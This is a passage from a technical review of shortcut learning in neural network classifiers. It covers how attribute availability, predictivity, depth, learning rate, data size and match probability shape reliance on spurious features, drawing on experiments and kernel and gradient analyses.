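$$\text{reliance}=\frac2n\left(\left|\sum_i\hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\right|-\left|\sum_i\hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is 1 if the classifier chooses the first class and 0 if it chooses the second. A classifier that follows only the shortcut chooses the first class on half the grid, always where $z_s$ is positive. The first sum is then $n/2$, the second is zero and the reliance is 1. A classifier that follows only the core attribute scores $-1$. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

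### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

In the first experiments on these vectors, Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer fully connected networks on 3,200 examples. When both attributes had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it predicted the label less well than the core attribute did. One example network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed $\sigma_{sc}$ to 0.4 or 0.8.

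They then kept the data fixed and changed the network. With a shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core attribute and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. The bias also depended on the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input. The ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In networks of the same size, starting from the same weights, ReLU and tanh units produced a larger bias than linear units. One hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a clear bias, while linear networks stayed close to the optimal classifier.

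When both attributes had the same amplification, networks relied more on the one with fewer layers of nesting to undo. This agrees with the XOR result, but the nested attributes differ in number of layers, not in kind.

The networks in these experiments started with random weights and were trained only on simple vectors, so the amplification of 64 can't be applied directly to photographs. The experiments do show that a network will use a less reliable attribute instead of a more reliable one when the less reliable one is large enough, even if both are linear functions of the input. The difficulty of computing XOR is therefore not the only reason a network may use the less reliable attribute.

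### Larger shapes and plainer backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues applied the same design to images. Each image contained a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. The shortcut's hidden number determined the circle's colour, and the core attribute's hidden number determined the square's. They enlarged the circle to make the shortcut more available.

The circle and the square each started at about 400 pixels, less than 1% of the area of a 224 by 224 image, and the largest circle covered five times as many. A ResNet18 trained from random weights became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew, although the two shapes' colours predicted the label equally well. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even when its colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's. Colour carried the information in both shapes, so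 the bias came from area alone, not from one kind of attribute being easier to learn.

The next experiments used photographs. The researchers drew training sets from the Waterbirds images, fixing the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background matched and fell on images where they conflicted. The gap widened much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. The same happened on CelebA, where the target was whether annotators had labelled the face attractive and the second attribute was whether the person was smiling.

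Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background and the smile are the more available attributes, because predictivity can't account for the extra reliance on them. But the optimal classifier in this comparison doesn't have to find the bird. A ResNet18 trained from random weights on 1,200 pictures does, and it probably misses many birds, so using the background may help it. A bias measured this way therefore includes both the effect of detecting some attributes poorly and the effect of giving well-detected attributes the wrong weight.

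They therefore changed the availability of the background directly. They made the bird larger, removed patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it, or covered it with one of two kinds of noise. For each kind of change, they trained at least 500 networks and tested them on conflict images. Networks identified more birds correctly with each of these changes. The background's predictivity explained only part of the variation.

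The direction was the same when the researchers trained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Pretraining reduced the reliance on backgrounds, but these changes still had an effect. Because the earlier layers were frozen, the correlated images can't have worsened the network's representation of birds, so here the changes must have affected how the last layer used the existing representation.

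Some of these changes affect more than the background's availability. Enlarging the bird makes it easier to see and hides some of the background. Turning a lake grey may make it look more like a field, and so less useful for predicting the label. The circle-and-square images separate availability from reliability better, but the photographs show that the effect isn't limited to artificial shapes.

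### The kernel result

To explain the bias, Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. Training such a network is approximately the same as fitting a *kernel regression*, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The kernel is the formula for similarity. For a linear network it is the dot product of two inputs. For a ReLU network it is

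$$k(x,x')=\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\,h(u),\qquad h(u)=\frac1\pi\left(u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\right),$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the inputs.

Attributes 1 and 2 have amplifications $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the centre of the $+1$ class in the plane of the two attributes is $v=(a_1\mu_1,a_2\mu_2)$. The analysis stretches one attribute of this centre slightly and compares the resulting predictions with the original ones. The agreement between the two sets of predictions is measured by $\gamma$, which equals 1 if they are the same apart from an overall scale. The sensitivity to attribute $i$, $\zeta_i$, is a derivative of $\gamma$ with respect to how far attribute $i$ is stretched. Hermann and colleagues count the network as biased towards availability if it is more sensitive to the more amplified attribute.

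In the linear case, every prediction is a multiple of one function, $v\cdot x$. Stretching an attribute changes only the multiple, so $\gamma$ stays at 1 and all its derivatives are zero. By this measure, a linear network has no availability bias at any amplification.

The ReLU network combines two functions. If stretching an attribute turns the centre by a small angle $\theta$, the weights on these functions are proportional to $\cos\theta$ and $(1+\cos^2\theta)/2$. The weights are equal when $\theta=0$ and separate very slowly, which gives

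$$\gamma\approx1-\frac{\theta^8}{512}.$$

Stretching attribute 1 by a factor of $1+\delta$ turns the centre by

$$\theta\approx\frac{a_1\mu_1a_2\mu_2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,\delta\left(1-\frac{a_1^2\mu_1^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,\delta\right).$$

The leading term is the same whichever attribute one stretches. The two sensitivities are therefore equal up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth:

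$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=\frac{5670}{\lVert v\rVert^{18}}(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\left(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2\right).$$

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the direction of the bias is the sign of

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1-a_2).$$

A positive sign means a bias towards the more available attribute, and a negative sign means the reverse. When both attributes predict the label equally well, the sign is positive whenever their amplifications differ. When the more available attribute predicts the label less well, the bias is towards it only if its amplification makes up for its lower $\mu$.

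Suppose the easier attribute has a predictivity of 0.85 and the harder one 0.90. The easier one wins if $1.036\,a_1>1.282\,a_2$, that is, if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The table gives the ratio for other predictivities of the easier attribute, with the harder one still at 0.90.

| Predictivity of the easier attribute | $\mu$ | Amplification ratio above which it wins |
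|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.253 | 5.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.524 | 2.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.842 | 1.52 |
| 0.85 | 1.036 | 1.24 |
| 0.90 | 1.282 | 1.00 |

These thresholds assume an infinitely wide network and noise so small that each class is nearly a single point. Hermann and colleagues also approximate $h(u)$ with the simpler $0.265(1+u)^2$, which gives 0.265 instead of the true 0.318 for inputs at right angles, and 1.06 instead of 1 for inputs in the same direction.

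The theorem also gives only the direction of the bias. By the formula above, stretching an attribute by 10% lowers $\gamma$ by less than one part in ten trillion, and the difference between the attributes is even smaller. The large biases in the experiments must therefore come from something this calculation doesn't include, such as the much larger amplifications, the extra depth or the course of training.

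The theorem also defines bias differently from the experiments, as a difference in sensitivity rather than as reliance beyond the optimal classifier's. In terms of the hidden numbers, the linear prediction in this analysis is proportional to $a_1^2\mu_1z_1+a_2^2\mu_2z_2$, so it gives an amplified attribute more weight when the two disagree. An ordinary linear regression fitted to plenty of data would cancel out the amplification, which is consistent with the small bias of the linear networks in the experiments.

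The linear model that Puli and colleagues trained had no such protection, because it could use noise to memorise the examples where the shortcut failed. A linear network is therefore unbiased only under certain conditions. The perfectly predictive attribute in their experiment also falls outside the Gaussian model, where a predictivity of 1 would require an infinite $\mu$, which no amplification could overcome.

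### More training data

The amount of training data can also change which attribute wins. On the compression account of Marty and colleagues, from March 2026, a network gives up a short rule that makes mistakes for a longer, more accurate one once the number of training images exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{c_{\text{simple}}-c_{\text{complex}}},$$

where $L$ is a rule's length in bits and $c$ is the number of bits per image needed to correct its errors.

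Suppose colour gives the right label 75% of the time and shape always does. Correcting the colour rule's errors takes 0.81 bits per image, and the shape rule needs no correction. If the shape rule takes 800 more bits to describe, the learner switches from colour to shape at about 1,000 images. The switch comes later when colour is right more often. At 98%, correcting the colour rule takes only 0.14 bits per image, and the learner switches at about 5,700 images.

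To test the theory, Marty and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green and trained networks to tell from the pixels whether a digit was at least 5. The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers and none of the convolutions that image classifiers normally use.

They couldn't calculate a rule's shortest description, so they estimated it from how quickly a network learns the rule. For each attribute, they made a dataset in which only that attribute predicted the label. They trained new networks on increasingly large portions of it and added up the extra loss on new images until the networks stopped improving. A rule that a network learns from a few images counts as short. This measures how easy an attribute is for a particular network and training method to learn, but it doesn't assume which attribute wins in competition, because each is tested alone.

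In the first test, shape always gave the right label and colour was right 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when they had few images and switched to shape at about the predicted number of images.

In the second test, the networks relied less on shape when they had more data. The researchers divided the images into two equal groups and gave each colour opposite meanings in the two groups, so that colour alone was useless. They also made shape indicate the wrong label 15% of the time. A column of black and white pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 50 patterns from its group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group, interpret the colour correctly and get every label right. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and used the patterns only when they had more, because this shortcut was more reliable than shape but harder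 to learn.

Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points were close to each other, with a correlation of 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding more patterns made them switch to patterns later. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch because it compares rules that each use one attribute. Marty and colleagues accept that the theory would need to include rules that combine several partly reliable attributes.

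The account can also be applied to the XOR experiment. Correcting the errors of the linear rule, which has a predictivity of 0.8, takes 0.72 bits per example. The XOR rule has a predictivity of 0.9 and takes 0.47 bits, which saves about 65 bits over 256 examples. Identifying the right pair of digits among 120 possible pairs takes only about 7 bits. The account can therefore explain the preference for the linear rule only if learning XOR took the network at least 65 bits more. This is plausible for gradient descent, but it shows that a rule with a short description in logic may have a long one in a network.

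### The learning rate

Gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, and the *learning rate* sets the size of each step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, 2025) trained networks at different learning rates on data with an easy but imperfect shortcut and a harder core attribute that always gave the label. They usually trained until the networks classified every training example correctly, then tested them on data where the shortcut no longer helped.

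In their simplest dataset, made of vectors, the label was the parity of one string of binary digits (whether it contained an odd number of 1s). The shortcut was the parity of a shorter string, which matched the label 90% of the time. Larger learning rates gave higher test accuracy. The researchers repeated the experiment on images, including coloured digits, pairs of digits of different brightness, and digits joined to CIFAR-10 photographs. The shortcut matched the label 90% or 97.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Larger rates helped in fully connected networks, plain convolutional networks and several ResNets. They also raised the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds.

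Raising the learning rate only works up to a point, since training fails if the steps are too large. Barsbey and colleagues stopped raising it when any run broke down or lost more than 25% of its test accuracy. Within that range, a large learning rate did at least as well as the other settings they tried, such as batch size and penalties on large weights.

One proposed explanation is based on confident mistakes. Networks usually learn the simple attribute first, so early in training they classify the matched examples correctly and the mismatched ones incorrectly. With a large learning rate, the weights grow quickly and the network becomes very confident in both its correct and incorrect predictions. Let $s$ be its confidence, the difference between its scores for the two classes. The usual loss is then $\log(1+e^{-s})$ on a matched example and $\log(1+e^{s})$ on a mismatched one. As $s$ grows,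 the loss on matched examples falls towards zero, while the loss on mismatched examples keeps rising.

If 10% of the examples are mismatched, they account for 10% of the loss at $s=0$, 32% at $s=1$ and 99% at $s=5$. A confident network therefore changes mainly in response to the examples on which the shortcut fails, much as if they had been given more weight. With a small learning rate, these examples influence the network less, and it can keep the shortcut while memorising them.

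Networks in which mismatched examples reached a larger share of the loss during training also did better on the test data, which supports this explanation. But a larger learning rate could cause both independently, and Barsbey and colleagues say they don't yet have a complete explanation. The data were the same at every learning rate, so neither the correlation nor the attributes can account for the difference between rates. The predictivity at which an easy attribute starts to win, such as 0.8 in the XOR experiment, may therefore change with the training settings, even for the same network.

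### Fully connected networks and transformers

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) compared fully connected networks with transformers of the kind used for language, using only vectors as data. Each attribute was the parity of a hidden half of the digits in a string. To learn it, a network has to identify every digit in that half, because missing even one leaves it with no information about the parity. A string of 8 digits has 70 possible halves and one of 16 has 12,870, so attributes are less available in longer strings. Paren could also make an attribute less reliable by making its parity wrong on a chosen share of examples.

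When a dataset had one attribute, the transformers did better than the fully connected networks at low predictivity but worse on long strings. The fully connected networks tended to memorise noisy examples, while the transformers tended either to learn the parity or to learn nothing.

Paren then put two attributes in competition, one with 8 digits and a predictivity of 0.85, the other with 6 to 12 digits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network always learned to use the more predictive attribute, even when it was harder. This fits the compression account, since an easy attribute kept its advantage only while data was limited. With fewer examples, the transformers did slightly better when the second attribute was unreliable, and the fully connected networks usually did better when it was reliable but long.

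These transformers had trained for longer on the larger datasets. With a fixed number of steps, more data could lower their accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of transformers on a single 18-digit parity that always gave the right label. "Fixed" means 10,000 training steps, and "scaled" means 1.25 steps per training example.

| Training examples | Fixed, training data | Fixed, new data | Scaled, training data | Scaled, new data |
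|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

At 8,000 examples the two step counts are equal, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% roughly shows how much results vary between runs. The fall to 50.1% is far larger than that gap. With 80,000 examples and only 10,000 steps, the transformers couldn't fit the training data, but ten times as many steps gave perfect accuracy. The prediction that more data favours the reliable attribute therefore holds only if training continues long enough to learn that attribute. Marty and colleagues trained their networks until performance stopped improving, so they wouldn't have seen this problem.

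A harder test used five weak attributes and one reliable one. The weak attributes were short parities, each with a predictivity of 0.6, and the reliable one was a parity of up to 14 digits that always gave the right label. If the errors of the five are independent, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time, so a network gains a lot by learning the sixth. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly. But when the weak attributes had 4 or 6 digits, neither network learned to use the reliable attribute if it had 10 or more digits. When the weak attributes had only 2 digits, both learned to use it until it reached 14 digits. Easier distractors apparently left the networks more able to learn the reliable attribute, which wouldn't be expected if networks simply favored easier attributes.

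Paren also trained both kinds of network on a constant supply of new examples. The fully connected networks improved throughout, but the transformers often did worse than with 8,000 examples, even though they trained for 100,000 steps.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. At the same width setting, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks. They also used a different learning rate and more regularisation, and received the digits one at a time as tokens. Paren chose the sizes so that the tasks would be neither trivial nor impossible for either type of network, and presents the results as differences between two complete set-ups. Parities also differ from most visual attributes, because all but one of the relevant digits together give no evidence about their parity, while even part of a bird gives some evidence about the bird.

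## Whether reliance rises steadily or jumps near perfect correlation

When the target attribute always predicts the label correctly, an ideal learner's reliance on a second attribute would stay flat at zero as the probability that the two match rises, though it might jump once they always match. Park and colleagues' networks instead followed texture more at every step from chance to certainty. Hermann and Lampinen, who measured decodability, found a pattern much closer to the flat line.

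### The sweep from 0.1 to 0.9

Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on Trifeature images in which one attribute always gave the label and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The correlated pair was shape and colour in some datasets and shape and texture in others, and the remaining attribute was independent of both. To save computing time, they trained ResNet-50 at only six match probabilities, from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared how well each attribute could be decoded from the trained network and from the untrained one.

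Training enhanced the target attribute at every match probability, but it generally preserved or suppressed the second attribute, and the amount of suppression stayed roughly constant over most of the range. In AlexNet, training slightly enhanced the second attribute only at a match probability of 0.9. Suppression was also largely constant in the layer just before ResNet-50's classifier. The researchers had expected the second attribute to become more decodable as its correlation with the target rose, perhaps even more decodable than before training.

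The second attribute is irrelevant at a match probability of 0.1, so for most of the range the networks represented a useful attribute about as poorly as a useless one. The flat stretch would remain if the results were plotted against information instead of match probability. With the seven colours used in training, colour supplies no information about shape when the match probability is at chance, but at 0.7 it supplies 1.15 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the shape.

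Training could only preserve or suppress colour where it was already perfectly decodable beforehand, so the absence of enhancement is more informative for shape and texture.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that the similarity between two networks' activations depended mainly on the target attribute, even when shape and texture were fairly strongly correlated. So two quite different measures changed little until the correlation was high.

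### The last step to certainty

In the shape-and-colour images, the biggest change was to shape, between match probabilities of 0.9 and 1. When shape was the target, training enhanced it at every match probability up to 0.9 but suppressed it in both networks at 1.

The number of images that contradict the colour rule helps explain this. The table gives the expected number in a training set of 4,900 images and the information needed to correct the colour rule's mistakes over the whole set, assuming seven colours and evenly spread mismatches.

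| Match probability | Images that contradict the colour rule | Per shape | Bits needed to correct the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 490 | 70 | 3,600 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 7 | 520 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.9, a network that uses only colour misclassifies 490 images, and learning shape would correct all of them. At 0.99, it could instead memorise the 49 exceptions, much as Puli and colleagues' linear model fitted about 100 exceptions using the noise in those examples. At 1, there are no mistakes for shape to correct. On Marty and colleagues' compression account, the last column shows the most that a longer shape rule could save.

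A training set can also lack exceptions when the match probability is slightly below 1. At 0.9999, a set of 4,900 images would contain about 0.5 exceptions on average, and about 61% of such sets would contain none. Networks trained on those sets would have no evidence against the colour rule, even though it sometimes fails.

Hermann and Lampinen did not test any match probability between 0.9 and 1, so their results can't show whether reliance changes only at certainty or whether the change is already substantial at 0.99. They also can't separate the effect of the share of exceptions from the effect of their number. Comparing networks trained on 490 images at 0.9 with networks trained on 4,900 at 0.99 would help, because both sets contain about 49 exceptions, although the larger set would also contain more images that aren't exceptions.

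### How correlation slows learning of the core attribute

Qiu and colleagues measured learning time instead of decodability. In their experiments on strings, they counted how many passes of 10,000 new examples a network needed to learn the core attribute. They considered it learned when the network's answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core attribute on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy.

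In some experiments, both attributes were parities, the products of several positions. In others, they were *staircase functions*, the sign of a sum such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, but using only some of a parity's positions doesn't improve its predictions.

Learning time changed little until the match probability reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. For parities, learning became much slower above 0.9. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this threshold arises because the spurious attribute's gradient exceeds the core attribute's only once the correlation is strong enough, and because a strong correlation makes it harder for training to undo what the network has learned about the spurious attribute.

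Their analysis of the first training step makes it possible to check the first suggestion. Let the spurious parity use $s$ positions and the core parity use $c$, and let $p$ be the match probability. Relative to irrelevant positions, the average gradients have the sizes

$$\left(p-\tfrac12\right)|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}|\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}|,$$

for the spurious and core positions respectively. Here $\xi_k$ measures how strongly the majority vote of the whole string correlates with the product of $k$ of its positions, and it generally shrinks as $k$ grows over the range that matters here.

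For a string of 21 positions and a core parity of ten, the spurious gradient becomes larger at the following match probabilities.

| Positions in the spurious parity | Match probability at which its gradient becomes larger |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.82 |

A threshold near 0.8 is therefore consistent with a spurious attribute almost as complicated as the core one. With four positions, the spurious gradient is already larger just above chance, so the first step alone can't explain why learning slows much later. The calculation also assumes special starting weights, so these values are only a guide to ordinary networks.

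What happens after the network learns the spurious attribute may matter more. Suppose the network uses only that attribute and gives its answer a probability of $p$, which is the best it can do without the core attribute. The gradient from each example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. This is $1-p$ on a matched example and $p$ on a mismatched one. Since a share $p$ of examples match and $1-p$ do not, the total signal for learning the core attribute is

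$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

With no correlation, $p=0.5$ and the signal is 0.5. Dividing the signal at any $p$ by 0.5 gives a relative gradient of $4p(1-p)$, the factor that Qiu and colleagues derive.

They also give a formula for the gradient once the network has begun to use the core attribute. As the network's confidence in that attribute grows, the formula approaches $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the square root of the earlier factor. The table shows both factors.

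| Match probability | Core gradient before the network learns the core attribute | Core gradient when it uses the core attribute confidently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If learning time were inversely proportional to the earlier gradient, the core attribute would take 1.6 times as long to learn at 0.8, 2.8 times as long at 0.9 and 25 times as long at 0.99. The formula has no threshold, but its graph looks nearly flat before rising steeply, which may account for part of the threshold seen in the experiments.

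The gradient remains positive at any match probability below 1. This helps explain how networks with unlimited data could still learn the core attribute at a match probability of 0.99, where each pass supplied about 100 new exceptions. But with a fixed set of 40,000 strings, strong correlation made final performance on parities much worse.

The starting weights also mattered. Qiu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on images that joined digits or clothing to vehicles. The strength of the correlation had little effect on networks pretrained on ImageNet, but more on networks that started with random weights. A pretrained network already has a good representation of vehicles, so it needs to learn less from exceptions to the correlation.

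### Steady pressure can produce a sudden switch

A small increase in correlation can strengthen a shortcut without changing any of the network's predictions. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analysed how the shortcut's contribution grows at the start of training. Their inputs are sums of a core vector $v_c$, a spurious vector $v_s$ and noise, and their network has one hidden layer. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model during the first training steps.

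In this phase, the spurious vector's contribution to the output is proportional to its squared length and to the difference between how often it appears with each label. With two equally common labels and match probability $p$, the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution is approximately

$$(2p-1)\frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2}{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}.$$

The ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution rises linearly from zero at chance. If the spurious vector is twice as long as the core vector, the spurious contribution overtakes the core contribution at $p=0.625$. The network's answers on conflict images can change abruptly at that point, even though the spurious contribution has no threshold.

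Yang and colleagues also analyse a later stage, in which the core attribute's contribution may remain small. Let $R_s$ and $R_c$ be the noise in the spurious and core attributes, each divided by that attribute's length. If mismatched examples are rare enough, the core attribute contributes at most about $\sqrt2R_s/R_c$ on matched examples, on a scale where the correct output is 1. If the spurious attribute is 20 times less noisy by this measure, that limit is about 0.07. The proof requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, so the result applies only when the match probability is near 1.

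*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) uses an even simpler setting. A linear classifier receives one core attribute and one shortcut attribute, each either $+1$ or $-1$, with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$. Training penalises large weights.

If the core attribute always gives the label, any match probability above chance pushes the shortcut's weight upwards from zero. The push is proportional to $2p-1$. But for every $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the trained weights satisfy

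$$0<w_s<w_c.$$

The classifier therefore follows the core attribute on every conflict image. As $p$ rises toward 1, its score on these images moves closer to zero, but its answer doesn't change. At $p=1$, the two attributes are identical in training, so the penalty makes their weights equal and the score on a conflict image is exactly zero. Reliance thus rises throughout the range when measured by weights, but changes only at $p=1$ when measured by answers.

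The classifier switches to the shortcut earlier if the core attribute sometimes gives the wrong label. Li shows that, when the two attributes' errors are independent, it switches as soon as the shortcut is more predictive than the core attribute. If the core attribute is right 77.5% of the time, the classifier switches once the shortcut is right more than 77.5% of the time.

Averaged over many small training sets, reliance on the shortcut could rise gradually even though the underlying rule has this sharp threshold. Li considers a learner that chooses whichever attribute makes fewer training errors, and gives a lower bound on the probability that it chooses the more predictive shortcut. If the core attribute is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%, the bound is about 54% with 100 examples and 99% with 600.

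A classifier that switches completely to the shortcut can do better or worse on new data than one that uses the core attribute. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time in training might be right 85% of the time in one new setting and 35% of the time in another. The classifier's error rate would be 15% in the first and 65% in the second, compared with 22.5% in both if it had used the core attribute. A developer can use the training correlation to judge whether the classifier is likely to use the shortcut, but to predict failure, they also need to know how that correlation changes in new data.

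### Scatter within groups

The spread of the images within each group can determine whether the effect of correlation looks gradual or sudden. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* analyses this in linear networks using the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel separates the output into patterns called eigenfunctions, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. After training for time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$.

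The analysis treats the inputs as clusters. A cluster that contains more examples, or lies farther from the origin, tends to produce a larger eigenvalue. If most examples share a shortcut, the classifier therefore learns shortcut-based patterns early.

The size of a cluster can also affect the final classifier. Suppose the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another and training minimises squared error. At the centre $\mu$ of a cluster that contains a share $\pi$ of the examples, the output in the direction of the correct label is

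$$\frac{\pi\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{V+\pi\lVert\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $V$ is the average variance within the clusters. With two equally common labels, each mismatched cluster contains a share $(1-p)/2$ of the examples. The table applies the formula to a mismatched cluster, with $\lVert\mu\rVert=1$ and a correct output of 1.

| Match probability | Tight clusters ($V=0.001$) | Scattered clusters ($V=0.1$) |
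|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 0.333 |
| 0.99 | 0.833 | 0.048 |
| 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.005 |

The same formula can produce either a steady change or a late jump, depending on how scattered the clusters are. With tight clusters, the classifier fits the exceptions almost as well at 0.9 as at chance, and its output falls sharply only near perfect correlation. With scattered clusters, its output has already fallen by more than half at 0.9.

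An experiment with a two-layer ReLU network and four clusters agreed with this account. Changing the cluster sizes moved the decision boundary when the clusters were scattered, but not when they were very tight. But photographs with the same background are unlikely to form clusters at right angles to one another, so the numbers in the table can't predict how an image classifier will behave.

### Learning XOR beside a linear shortcut

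*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses a nonlinear network throughout training, not just its first steps. The input has $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the XOR of two of them, and a third coordinate is a shortcut that matches the label with probability $p$. Both layers learn at the same time.

The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially soon after training begins. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a much larger head start, by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. Let $q$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label of a typical matched example. After the initial phase, the change in a neuron's shortcut weight $w$ at each step is roughly

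$$\eta w(p-q).$$

The shortcut grows while the network's confidence $q$ is below the match probability $p$. If $p$ is fixed below 1, confidence can reach $p$ and growth can stop or reverse, which gives the network a chance to learn XOR. If $p$ is close enough to 1, the shortcut keeps growing throughout the period studied, and the confident answers on matched examples reduce the gradient for XOR.

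The theorem covers only this second case. It requires the mismatched share, $1-p$, to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of coordinates, $d$, grows. Given roughly enough examples to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy then approaches 100% on matched examples and 0% on mismatched ones. The shortcut can therefore dominate before the correlation is perfect, but the theorem doesn't give a fixed match probability at which that happens.

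For a fixed match probability, the paper offers simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron. The neuron first learns the shortcut, and its XOR weight then grows from a small starting value $w_0$. With $g=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the time until the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight is approximately

$$\frac{\log(\sqrt g/w_0)}{2p(1-p)g}.$$

For a starting weight of 0.01, this time is 11 units at $p=0.8$, 13 at 0.9, 59 at 0.99 and 404 at 0.999. It changes little at moderate correlations and rises steeply as $p$ approaches 1, much like the learning times that Qiu and colleagues measured. In the simulations, the network could learn XOR given enough mismatched examples, and it kept some neurons that used the shortcut.

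### Why the experiments give different curves

The experiments differ in their targets, their training data and what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Target attribute | Second attribute | Training data | Measure | Result as match probability rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | Shape, colour or texture | Another of these attributes | 4,900 images | Decodability of the second attribute | Roughly constant suppression, with slight enhancement at 0.9 in AlexNet |
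| Qiu and colleagues | A parity or staircase function | A simpler function of other positions | Unlimited new strings | Time to learn the target | Little change up to about 0.8, then a steep rise |
| Park and colleagues, fully trained networks | Object in a CIFAR-10 photograph | Texture laid over the photograph | A fixed set of photographs | Conflict images classified by texture | 6.8% at 0.10, 29.0% at 0.25, 55.8% at 0.50, 74.7% at 0.75 and 100% at 1 |

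A network can rely more on an attribute without that attribute becoming easier to decode. In Park and colleagues' experiments with frozen encoders, the representations stayed the same at every match probability, but the classifiers fitted to them relied more on texture as that probability rose. The AlexNet networks could likewise have relied more on colour at 0.8 than at 0.1 without representing it any better.

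The targets also differed in difficulty. Park and colleagues' fully trained networks often failed to recognise the object, so texture could be useful to them even when the match probability was well below 1. If a network switches to texture suddenly, but at a different match probability for each photograph, its average reliance on texture can still rise steadily.

Hermann and Lampinen's results fit this explanation. Reliance on the easier attribute rose in their binary strings, where the harder attribute predicted the label imperfectly, but stayed flat in their images, where the target attribute always predicted the label.

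Park and colleagues' curves also differed in how steadily they rose. For digits and frozen encoders, the share of conflict images classified by texture rose by 26 points between match probabilities of 0.10 and 0.75, then by 66 points between 0.75 and 1. Digits are easier to recognise than the objects in CIFAR-10, so one would expect a later and steeper rise. But the exact shape of that rise is unknown because there are no measurements between 0.75 and 1.

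Training length can change the match probability at which reliance seems to jump. Suppose the time needed to learn the core attribute is inversely proportional to $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the match probability, and researchers stop every network after twice the time needed at $p = 0.5$. The networks would then have learned the core attribute only at match probabilities below about 0.85. With ten times the time needed at $p = 0.5$, this limit would rise to about 0.97, and with unlimited new data it would approach 1.

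## What validation with held-out attribute values can show

Hermann and Lampinen analysed the version of each network that scored best on a validation set, a set of images not used for training, rather than always using the final version. Some attributes in these images had values that the network had never seen, so a rule based on those attributes alone would fail. But a network can pass this kind of test and still follow colour on every conflict image.

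### Seven values in training, three held out

Hermann and Lampinen split each attribute's ten values into seven for training and three held out, in five different ways. In validation images, the target attribute took only its seven training values, because the network had no output for the other three. The other two attributes could take any of their ten values, but every validation image had a held-out value of at least one of them. For example, a network trained to classify shapes could be tested on a triangle with a new colour, a new texture or both.

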